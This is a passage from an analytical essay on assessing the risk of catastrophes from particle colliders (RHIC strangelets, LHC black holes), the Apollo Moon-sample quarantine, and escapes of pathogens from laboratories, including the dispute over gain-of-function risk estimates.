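The supernova bound is much smaller, but it still allows 120 expected deaths. Kent asks whether any government would have approved RHIC if the machine were certain to kill 120 people. He guesses that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths. De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The multiplication is standard. A stronger objection would have been that the bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it.

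Dar and colleagues had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of disasters over that time is one, so their bound allows a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed during the run. Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake when they called the supernova limit "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". At the value they treated as safe, RHIC would be expected to make at least one dangerous strangelet.

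In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses how four capable physicists went wrong. Take the case in which the bound was one in 10,000. If RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 on the Moon. Let q be the expected number of dangerous strangelets at RHIC, which for small values is nearly the same as the probability of making one. The Moon should then have had about 10,000q of them, and its chance of having escaped them all is

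P(Moon survives) = e^(−10,000q).

If q is 1, the Moon's chance of surviving is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a decimal that begins with more than 4,000 zeros. Kent suspects that Busza and colleagues thought this number was so small that no realistic change in q could matter. That would be true if q multiplied the probability, but it multiplies the exponent. If q is one in 10,000, the chance is e⁻¹, or 37%, so the Moon's survival is unsurprising. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, its survival rules out only values of q above about three in 10,000.

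After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases and tightened their calculations. They declined to decide what risk was acceptable and rested their case on theory. Kent considers this position defensible, but different from the one the public and the government had heard. He understood that Washington had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought authorisation again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original report.

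### Kent's limit and the objections to it

Kent derives his own limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing about five people is the most that society will tolerate, a disaster that kills six billion should be about a billion times less likely, or 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Including the people who might live during the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

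One objection to such a strict limit on risk is that it ignores the benefits of research. Kent partly agrees, since a discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But that argument would justify taking a risk, and physicists had told the public that there was hardly any risk. Others object that the limit would halt progress. Kent replies that nobody has shown this, and that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly lowered the bounds on the risk from RHIC. Some also object that people value other things besides staying alive, and Kent answers that no other value is as widely shared.

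Kent gives most attention to the "asteroid test", which people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller, or much smaller, than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid big enough to cause mass extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing to the far larger number who die of natural causes. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable. In any case, the test would have done little to support the case for RHIC, because Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is about the same size as the asteroid risk.

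Kent's limit is difficult to apply in practice. If a safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, keeping the total risk to 10⁻¹⁵ requires the chance of disaster if it fails to be at most 10⁻¹². It is hard to imagine any report establishing that. The limit is less useful as a rule for approving experiments than for showing how far the physicists' idea of a small risk was from the standard for nuclear waste.

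### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised another objection to the cosmic-ray argument. Observers can be born only on planets that have not yet been destroyed, so however common such catastrophes are, all observers will find that their own planet has survived so far. The Earth's long survival therefore does not seem to rule out even very frequent catastrophes, such as vacuum decay sterilising a typical region of space every 10,000 years.

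The fact that we could only ever observe a surviving Earth matters less for strangelets and black holes, because astronomers can look at objects whose destruction would have left the Earth unharmed. All the planets from Mercury to Neptune are still there, and some stars are more than 10 billion years old. Astronomers have no such evidence about vacuum decay, because its bubble would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming.

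Tegmark and Bostrom's remedy uses the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and let τ be the average time before a catastrophe sterilises a given region. A region stays intact until time t with probability e^(−t/τ), so the formation dates that observers find for their own planets should follow

f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

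If natural catastrophes destroyed planets often, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late enough to rule out, with 99.9% confidence, an average time before destruction of less than 1.1 billion years, so the natural risk is at most about one in a billion per year. Tegmark and Bostrom took from the Brookhaven report that nature would trigger such events at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator, which gave them an upper limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators.

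Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that the factor e^(−t/τ) assumes a catastrophe can spoil a region before its planets exist. A strangelet or an asteroid that arrived that early would have nothing to destroy. If a planet is at risk only once it has formed, its chance of reaching a given age is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date is no evidence about the risk. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom apply the method only to vacuum decay and thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They keep the figure of 10⁻¹², to which Kent had a separate objection. He argued that, on the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, the relevant collisions happen only ten times as often in nature as in accelerators, so the limit would be 10⁻¹⁰.

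The idea behind the correction is also disputed. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the idea to asteroids and supervolcanoes, and argued that the historical record makes people systematically underestimate such dangers. Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

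A common analogy compares survivors to a woman fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Her catch can't show whether the pond contains smaller fish. Thomas points out that this is true only because the size of the holes doesn't depend on the fish. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the big holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. He thinks survival is more like the second case, because people are much more likely to exist this late in the Earth's history if catastrophes are rare. He also imagines a Martian observer who would exist whatever happened to the Earth. The Martian could plainly treat the Earth's survival as a sign of low risk, and Thomas sees no good reason for people on Earth to reason differently.

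The dispute is over whether one's own existence counts as evidence. If there are enough inhabited planets, someone will survive somewhere even when catastrophes are common, so survival can seem to prove nothing. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, concludes that the selection effect depends on this assumption of very many planets and on one other, neither of which the original paper spelled out. Thomas's argument is stronger if one accepts ordinary rules for updating on evidence. That weakens one example from Ord and colleagues, who describe the selection effect as a demonstrated flaw in the RHIC safety case that went unnoticed for five years. The confusion over the exponent is a clearer case of error, and it went unnoticed for months.

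### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, was building the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Dar and colleagues had warned that their safety margin for lead collisions there would be about 50,000 times smaller than at RHIC. Their method could show only that the risk over ten years was below about one in a thousand. They suggested finding better limits or relying more on theory. By 2008, RHIC had also produced data that, according to CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), reinforced the case that the LHC could not make strangelets.

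Black holes had become a more serious concern. Busza and colleagues had called it a "pipe dream" to expect accelerators to reach the energies at which gravity becomes strong, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. The conclusion about RHIC had other support, but the calculation with a margin of 10²² relied on a theory of gravity that might not hold.

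Most physicists expected such black holes to lose energy through Hawking radiation and evaporate at once. Nobody had ever observed this process, and critics asked whether CERN could assume it would happen. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with a series of arguments, each designed to hold if the one before it fails.

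They first argue that a black hole made in a collider would evaporate. Stephen Hawking's original derivation of evaporation used assumptions that now look invalid, but several other derivations reach the same result without them. Quantum mechanics also implies that a heavy object will decay unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law protects a black hole made from ordinary particles. Such a black hole should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

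Suppose that black holes made in a collider were stable instead of evaporating. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them have one. Cosmic rays would have been making the same black holes in the atmosphere, and although these would move very fast, electrical forces would stop the charged ones inside the Earth or the Sun. Both have survived, so charged black holes must be harmless. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge, but it would do so by a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation, and there is no worked-out theory in which a black hole can discharge without also evaporating. Safety arguments that share a theory usually give less protection than independent ones, but here, if the shared theory were wrong, the black holes would probably stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would be evidence that they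 are harmless.

Giddings and Mangano then suppose that the black holes are both stable and neutral. How fast one would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow significantly. If it is greater, the Earth could be in danger sooner. But cosmic rays would also be making black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral ones. These stars would then have died much younger than the ages astronomers observe. Their survival excludes stable black holes for any distance above about 1.5 nanometres.

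The two ranges overlap, leaving no value at which the Earth would be in danger. Either limit could be wrong by a factor of ten without opening a gap. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. The evidence from white dwarfs does not depend on whether the Earth has been lucky, so this layer of the argument also avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's objection.

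### How likely disaster would be if the argument failed

Ord and colleagues praise this structure but deny that it settles the matter. The total risk must be at least as large as the part that comes from argument failure. If society will accept at most L expected deaths, and there are 6.5 billion people, then

P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ L / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L.

Ord and colleagues illustrate this by setting L, the acceptable number of expected deaths, at 1,000 and the chance that the safety argument is unsound at one in 10,000, which they consider generous to CERN. The chance of disaster if the argument is unsound then has to be below 0.15%, or about one in 650. They think it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument.

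Whether the 0.15% requirement is demanding depends on what else would have to be true for a disaster to happen. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, extra dimensions must exist and be the right size for the LHC to make one. The black hole must then fail to evaporate, lose its charge anyway, and grow quickly, and the evidence from dense stars must be wrong in some way. If each of these five conditions had an independent one in ten chance, even after the safety argument had failed, the probability of disaster would be one in 100,000. In reality the conditions are not independent, and a deep error in physics might make several of them likelier at once. A danger that nobody has thought of might also need fewer steps. Still, 0.15% is a fairly loose requirement for a disaster that depends on so many speculative conditions.

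It becomes much stricter if society will accept fewer deaths, or if safety arguments fail more often.

| Acceptable expected deaths | Highest chance of disaster after a failure, if 1 in 10,000 arguments fail | The same, if 1 in 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 6.5 million |

Kent thinks people would accept at most ten expected deaths. At that limit, the five-step estimate passes in one column and fails in the other. The inequality shows that approval of the LHC depended on two judgements the safety reports had not made explicit, about how many expected deaths are acceptable and how likely disaster would be if the physics were wrong. It does not show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

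Ord and colleagues have a stronger case against the RHIC bounds. They count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, about a million times the annual risk the argument is supposed to establish. Dar and colleagues' argument about supernovae is also a single chain of reasoning, with no backup except the theory it was meant to replace.

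Physicists often answer such criticism by asking for a mechanism. Dar and colleagues observe that an ad hoc hypothesis can defeat any argument. For example, strangelets might stop growing at exactly the mass of the Earth, so that stars could carry them without exploding, but the constants of nature would need to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹. Busza and colleagues complain that worst-case analysis ends up relying on assumptions that "bend, if not break, the laws of physics". This is a good reply to a critic who treats every imaginable flaw as equally worrying, but a weaker one to Kent, who objected to what the physicists had concluded from their own numbers. Two other physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, found the RHIC bounds reassuring but agreed with Kent on one point. "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough", they wrote.

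### What the critics changed

None of the critics found a way for a collider to destroy the Earth, and both machines went ahead, but the safety arguments improved. Kent got a misleading assurance withdrawn. Doubts about Hawking radiation led Giddings and Mangano to work out what would happen if black holes didn't emit it, and their analysis is far stronger than the few paragraphs on black holes in the RHIC report.

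The people who made these improvements were mostly physicists. Kent worked at Cambridge and had financial support from CERN, and Mangano was a CERN employee. Both could follow the calculations, which someone with no ties to physics might have found difficult. But noticing that a bound of one in 10,000 was alarming took someone willing to treat the question as one of risk. Marburger's panel had consisted entirely of physicists with research grants from the US Department of Energy, which also funded RHIC.

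Kent had asked for research well before any potentially dangerous experiment, and for prior agreement on an acceptable limit. He has had some success with the first request. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did the same sort of analysis for a collider that was still only proposed, using several astrophysical sources of black holes that nobody had considered before. Agreeing on a limit is harder because physics alone cannot determine one.

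## The quarantine of Apollo astronauts and Moon samples

The only sure precaution against strangelets was not to run the collider. In the 1960s NASA, the American space agency, faced a danger about as speculative but had more options. Astronauts returning from the Moon might carry microbes to which nothing on Earth was resistant. NASA built an expensive quarantine to isolate the crew, the capsule and the rocks until it knew they were harmless. The Moon turned out to be lifeless, so nobody needed the quarantine, but it shows how carefully experts carried out a precaution that most of them thought unnecessary.

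### The fear of lunar microbes

In 1960 the Space Science Board, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, advised NASA that life might exist elsewhere in the solar system. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011) explains that radiation and extreme temperatures would kill microbes on the Moon's surface, but that cold and vacuum might preserve them not far below it. The astronomer Carl Sagan compared the danger from such microbes to the measles that had killed so many people in Polynesia. NASA took little notice until a senator, Margaret Chase Smith, raised the matter at a budget hearing in April 1963. Managers promised her studies but, according to Meltzer, did not follow through.

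In July 1964 the Board held a two-day conference with biologists, public health officials, the Army and NASA. The participants thought life on the Moon extremely unlikely but could not rule it out. According to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), they feared that a lunar organism might kill life on Earth outright, or flourish and crowd out native species, as crabgrass takes over a lawn. The conference recommended isolating everything that came back, keeping astronauts in quarantine for at least three weeks, and rehearsing with harmless microbes.

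The participants did not expect a quarantine to hold forever. The fullest study of what followed is historian Dagomar Degroot's *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023), which draws on archives. According to the summary of his findings in Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, the scientists agreed that quarantine was both necessary and futile. People would probably fail to contain a microscopic organism, so the best they could do was slow its release until someone developed a countermeasure. Even a few weeks' delay might have been valuable, if the barriers held that long.

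### The planned chain of containment

The Public Health Service, which could keep infectious travellers out of the country, pressed NASA hardest for a quarantine. At a meeting in September 1965, a NASA geologist argued that ultraviolet light and heat probably sterilised the lunar surface, so samples from it needed less care. James Goddard, head of what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), replied that microbes might survive in sheltered spots, and nobody there could refute him. He wanted an effective quarantine even if it cost $50 million. The Service also warned that it would refuse entry to astronauts who came home under the relaxed procedures of earlier flights. Soon afterwards, a NASA engineering chief told his staff that they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the Earth", regardless of the effect on weight, cost and schedule.

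Under the strictest version of the plan, the capsule would splash down in the Pacific and stay sealed, with the astronauts inside, while a ship's crew hoisted it aboard. The astronauts would then move into a converted Airstream trailer that could isolate six people for ten days. A ship, a plane and a truck would carry the trailer to Houston, where Congress had paid for a Lunar Receiving Laboratory. The astronauts would live there until three weeks after their first contact with Moon dust. Technicians would handle the rocks through gloves built into sealed cabinets, and expose animals and plants to lunar material to see whether they fell ill. Anyone who touched the material by accident would join the astronauts in quarantine. The technicians signed agreements not to break out, and accepted that their families could not claim their bodies if they died.

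*Restricted by Whom?* (Pugel, 2017), a NASA talk on the history of the quarantine rules, says planners were to assume that dangerous, replicating organisms existed on the Moon, and to put the preservation of human life ahead of the quarantine. In practice, "human life" meant the people inside the barrier. If the organisms were as dangerous as planners were to assume, breaking quarantine to save those few people could have killed many more. According to Deccan Herald, the laboratory's procedures for fires and medical emergencies also involved breaking isolation, so an astronaut gravely ill from a lunar microbe might have been let out of quarantine because of that illness.

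### A committee that needed NASA's consent

NASA proposed an interagency advisory committee on back contamination (bringing alien organisms to Earth) so that it could deal with the regulators in one place. The regulatory agencies had the word "advisory" removed from the committee's name, but NASA still treated it as advisory. Pugel reports that NASA held six of the eleven seats and that the committee had no voting procedure. The chairman, David Sencer, came from the Public Health Service and had succeeded Goddard at the CDC.

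NASA and the regulators took more than eighteen months to agree on what the committee could do. In August 1967 the regulators promised to take no action that might affect the lunar programme, such as refusing entry to the astronauts, unless the committee recommended it unanimously. Since NASA was a member, it could block any such recommendation, so the Public Health Service's own legal power now depended on NASA's consent. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, except where the safe conduct of the mission required it. Carter observes that NASA could have stretched this exception to cover almost anything.

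In the spring of 1969, some members of the committee still wanted the capsule recovered unopened, with filters on its vents. Deke Slayton, who ran flight crew operations, refused. He argued that with the filters, carbon dioxide and heat would become intolerable within about ten minutes, and his recovery experts said the capsule was too heavy to lift with the crew inside. Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences, thought that opening the hatch at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. He wrote that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop".

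Sencer protested to NASA's administrator that the recovery plan violated "the concept of containment", but in the same letter he accepted it for the first landing. According to Carter, Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who had kept America from reaching the Moon by the end of the decade. In a second letter that day, Sencer said regulators could not certify the laboratory as it stood, and listed 22 necessary changes. NASA put a senior engineer in charge of the repairs. The committee could improve the precautions as long as the launch date did not change, and it also obtained a cleaning routine for the flight home and protective suits for the astronauts and the divers who would meet them.

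### Where containment failed

Moon dust stuck to the astronauts' suits and came into the lunar module with them. They could smell it when they took off their helmets. *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* (Felton, 2023) quotes Degroot's judgement that removing it all was "clearly impossible" and that a pathogen in it would easily have infected the crew. The astronauts vacuumed the capsule on the way home, and NASA relied on air filters to trap the remaining dust.

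On 24 July 1969 the capsule vented air as it descended, then landed in the Pacific. A diver opened the hatch and passed in the protective suits. Other divers sprayed disinfectant around the vents and the hatch, but air from the capsule had already escaped. There was seawater inside the suits when the astronauts took them off, which suggests that the suits leaked too. The committee was satisfied that containment had held during the recovery, presumably because it had agreed to the open hatch in advance. John Rummel, later NASA's planetary protection officer, disagreed, saying "we would have been toast" if lunar organisms able to reproduce in the ocean had been aboard.

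NASA had known for months that the laboratory, the last barrier, was unreliable. CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms*, citing Degroot's paper, reports that an examination in October 1968 found 82 problems, including cabinet gloves that cracked and leaked. A second review in December found about 140. In a full rehearsal the following March, no laboratory completed its work without a break in containment. The autoclaves, steam chambers for sterilising equipment, kept filling with water, and officials had been asking for repairs for almost a year when the astronauts returned.

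John Hodge, who led the December review, proposed testing the building with the bacterium that causes Q fever, a disabling but rarely fatal illness. NASA objected strongly, and the committee advised against it. If the building leaked, the test could have made much of Houston ill just before the launch. The objection was reasonable, but it shows how little confidence NASA and the committee had in the barriers. A team from the committee inspected the laboratory in May, but no one came back to verify that NASA had made the changes the team asked for. Instead, NASA's own test directors certified that their areas were ready, and the last certificate was signed less than a day before splashdown.

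Failures began almost at once. A technician handling film from the Moon found dust on one of the magazines and a note from the astronaut Buzz Aldrin saying he had dropped the magazine on the lunar surface. The technician and the colleagues with him went into quarantine. Over the following days, cabinet gloves tore, a bag of samples leaked, and an autoclave sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. Carter, writing in 2001, counted two breaches and six quarantined staff. Degroot counted 24 workers exposed to lunar material in the weeks after the crew's return, and found that NASA had largely hidden the failures from the public.

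The evidence supports Degroot's conclusion that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". He also writes that the flawed procedures would have accelerated the release of lunar microbes. That is harder to accept if he is comparing them with no quarantine at all, since the astronauts would then have gone straight home to their families.

The leaks could also have confused the search for life, because microbes that got into the laboratory from outside would be hard to tell from any brought back from the Moon. The crew of Apollo 12 returned with a camera from an unmanned probe that had landed on the Moon more than two years earlier, and the laboratory found living bacteria inside it, of an ordinary species from the human throat. Scientists at the time concluded that a technician had breathed on the camera before launch and that the bacteria had survived on the Moon,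 but the bacteria could equally have come from the laboratory staff.

### What officials knew and what they said

According to Degroot, federal officials privately agreed that if the Moon had microbes, Apollo would release them on Earth. In public, NASA said it could protect the planet. Its deputy administrator told Congress in 1966 that although the probability was very low, "we, of course, must not take any risks". Before the landing, staff in Houston assured reporters that NASA was taking every precaution.

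Some people outside the programme were suspicious at the time. Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?* reported complaints from Martin Alexander, a Cornell University microbiologist, who said people in the programme had told him, "Of course, it's a sham, but what else could we do?" That is hearsay from a critic, but it fits what Degroot found in the archives. Alexander wanted NASA to publish its plans in full and ask other scientists for frank criticism.

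Many officials privately knew that the quarantine would probably leak, so they were careless rather than complacent. NASA had accepted a containment standard, repeatedly found that it was falling short, and launched on schedule anyway. Degroot thinks the main reason was fear that a delay would let Soviet cosmonauts reach the Moon first.

### Whether low odds excuse a leaky quarantine

NASA's defenders can point out that most scientists expected the Moon to be sterile, and were right. Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's flight controllers, later blamed the quarantine programme on "a few scientists crying wolf". The dangers to the crew, by contrast, were familiar. One astronaut had nearly drowned when an earlier capsule sank, and three men could have suffocated in a cabin kept sealed in the tropical Pacific to contain organisms that probably did not exist.

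George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million. A few months later he put it at one in a billion, which he called the biological community's best estimate. Carter, who noticed the change, does not explain it. About 3.4 billion people were alive then, so if the material would have killed everyone, the two estimates imply 34 and 3.4 expected deaths.

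Those deaths would occur only if the organism escaped. Let p be the probability that a mission brings back such an organism, e the probability that it then escapes, and N the world's population. Then

expected deaths = p × e × N.

A quarantine can reduce only e. If its designers expect it to fail, e stays close to one and the quarantine prevents almost nothing. A low p is a reason to think the flight acceptable even without a quarantine, but it doesn't make a leaky quarantine more effective.

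The same formula gives a rough test of Slayton's argument. Suppose that keeping the capsule sealed would have added a one in twenty chance of killing all three astronauts, or 0.15 expected deaths. At Mueller's lower odds, sealing it would still have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of escape by about 4.4 percentage points, since 0.15 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 0.044. But a sealed capsule would have helped only if the laboratory also contained the organism, and it probably would not have. If the worst case was an organism that killed one person in a hundred, the expected deaths at those odds would have been only 0.034, less than the 0.15 from sealing the capsule, and the crew's safety should have come first.

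Slayton may have been right in 1969, given the capsule and laboratory he had. But NASA had accepted the duty of containment in 1965, when there was more time to design a better recovery or a laboratory that worked. It could also have admitted that the quarantine would probably fail and argued that the odds justified going anyway, and many people might have agreed. Instead, it promised protection it did not expect to deliver, and so decided for everyone else that the risk was worth taking.

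### Samples from Mars

NASA dropped the quarantine of astronauts after Apollo 14 in 1971. Quarantine is now a more serious question for samples from Mars, which is far more likely than the Moon to have had life. Payload's *House Minibus Bill Would Kill Mars Sample Return* reports that NASA's Perseverance rover has collected at least 33 samples for a later mission to return to Earth, and that the estimated cost of the programme reached $11 billion. In January 2026 Congress ended support for the programme, so the samples' return is currently unfunded. Congress left $110 million for future Mars missions, and Foust, in *Senators seek increased funding for NASA Mars missions*, reports that four senators have asked for at least $400 million for the following year.

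National Geographic explains that Moon rocks are kept in rooms where air always flows outward to keep dirt out. A laboratory for Mars samples would also have to prevent microbes from escaping, so designers plan "containment inside of containment" and have borrowed ideas from laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that in 2026 a biologist and a former Pentagon strategist proposed building the quarantine laboratory on the Moon. A leak there would not reach the Earth directly, although people and equipment would still have to come back.

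The review arrangements have changed less than the engineering. According to Pugel in 2017, a 1977 presidential directive requires NASA to notify the White House science office of any experiment that might have major or lasting effects on the environment. That office reviews the plan with the White House's environmental council, and NASA must prepare an evaluation of the environmental effects. Apollo had no such environmental review, and several agencies that would now take part, including the Environmental Protection Agency, did not exist in 1969. But Apollo also went through White House approval, under a 1963 memorandum, and the White House had set the deadline for the landing.

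Pugel listed the interagency committee for Mars samples as still to be determined. This left open the crucial question from 1967, whether regulators could stop a mission over NASA's objection. NASA has little reason to settle it soon now that the programme is cancelled. China may face the problem first, as Space Odyssey Hub's *Mars Sample Return* describes China's Tianwen-3 mission as on track to bring back the first samples from Mars. An American committee would have no authority over how China contained them.

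## Laboratory accidents and the oversight of dangerous pathogen research

In 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a common gut bacterium. His colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape, and talked him out of it. In 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked biologists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Some biologists thought the pause unnecessary, but AI Impacts reports that they all complied.

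### The Asilomar conference

The pause lasted until 1975, when scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow it. They agreed that most of the research could resume under strict guidelines, but that nobody should experiment with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, then made the guidelines a condition of its grants. The organisers had invited twelve journalists to the meeting, perhaps because they feared accusations of a cover-up so soon after Watergate.

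Berg later concluded that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks. But he said in 2007 that they had had no data and that "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". In 2015 he recalled that the committee had privately thought there was little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk".

His defence is reasonable. The pause caused some delay, and over the following decades biologists gained experience with the safer experiments and many of the guidelines lapsed. The people who asked for the pause were also delaying their own research. They had no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger, so their caution was more credible than their reassurance would have been.

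### Infections and escapes

Accident reports give some evidence of how well laboratories follow their rules. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and news reports. They found 309 people infected with 51 pathogens, and eight deaths. Half of the infections came from one type of salmonella, including 109 in a single American outbreak among students and laboratory staff in 38 states. Mistakes in procedure, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections.

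The review also lists 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got past a laboratory's barriers, and the harm they caused varies widely. One entry is a set of old smallpox samples found in cold storage at the NIH in 2014, when staff were moving laboratories. Nobody was infected. Another is a 2019 leak from a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that also infects people. The factory used expired disinfectant, live bacteria escaped in the waste gas, and 10,528 people became infected. Officials reported no deaths.

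A smaller escape was more worrying because the virus could spread from person to person. In the spring of 2004, a student at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS, although she did not work with the virus. She travelled home by train while ill. Her mother nursed her, caught the disease and died, and a hospital nurse who caught it infected five other people. Investigators then found that two more students from the same department had caught SARS in February, apparently because one of them had failed to kill the virus in a sample. A researcher also fell ill in April, bringing the total to 11 cases. Blacksell and colleagues report that 747 people were exposed.

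The Lanzhou factory was careless, and the Beijing institute seems to have been complacent too, since its staff trusted a method of killing the virus that the health ministry had neither verified nor recommended. They could have recognized the danger from the February infections, before anyone outside the institute fell ill.

The review's totals of 309 infections and eight deaths cover only people who worked or studied in laboratories, so they leave out the residents of Lanzhou and the student's mother. The totals are probably far too low even for laboratory workers and students. The United States accounts for 238 of the infections and China for 11, which is more likely to reflect differences in reporting than in safety. In 1951, researchers surveyed about 5,000 American laboratories directly and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Laboratories may have become safer since then, but Blacksell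 and colleagues could count only the cases people chose to publish, and they warn that their data may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

Selective reporting can also make accidents look worse than they usually are. Records from 1901 to 2024 contain 70 accidental leaks, of which 56 led to infections in the community and 29 to deaths. Many of these leaks probably came to light only because somebody fell ill, so the share of all leaks that infect the public is probably lower. Most of the 16 escapes in the more recent list caused no known infections.

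None of these lists gives the chance of an accident per laboratory per year, because they leave out laboratories that had no accidents.

### How likely a laboratory is to start a pandemic

That chance became a public issue in 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that he had made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people in influenza studies, and natural H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and tried to calculate the risk. Their estimate multiplies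 two numbers:

yearly chance of a pandemic = yearly chance of a laboratory infection × chance that the infection spreads worldwide.

They calculated the first number from American records of work with the most tightly regulated pathogens from 2004 to 2010. Over 2,044 laboratory-years, four people caught infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The resulting rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year is probably an underestimate, because that total also includes laboratories at other levels. The second number, 5% to 60%, came from models of influenza. Multiplying the two gives about 0.01% to 0.1% a year for each laboratory.

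They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. These inputs give a death toll of about 17 million to 1.6 billion, but the paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like 20 million with a zero dropped, because 2 million deaths would imply a minimum of 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year, while the paper gives 2,000. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, repeats the paper's figures without comment.

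Six weeks later Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation ignored the precautions at his laboratory. He began with the same accident records and concluded that someone there would catch a virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. That is about 40 million times less often than their method implies. The table shows how much each step in his calculation contributes to the difference.

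| Fouchier's step | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none | 4 | Treats zero as "less than one" |
| Ten people have access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Staff numbers |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | 80% effectiveness |
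| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some clinical support |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact instead of about 100 |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | Assumption |
| All steps together | About 40 million | |

Fouchier's multiplication is correct, so the dispute is about the inputs. The three largest factors, 10, 100 and 100, together lower his risk estimate by a factor of 100,000. Without them, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

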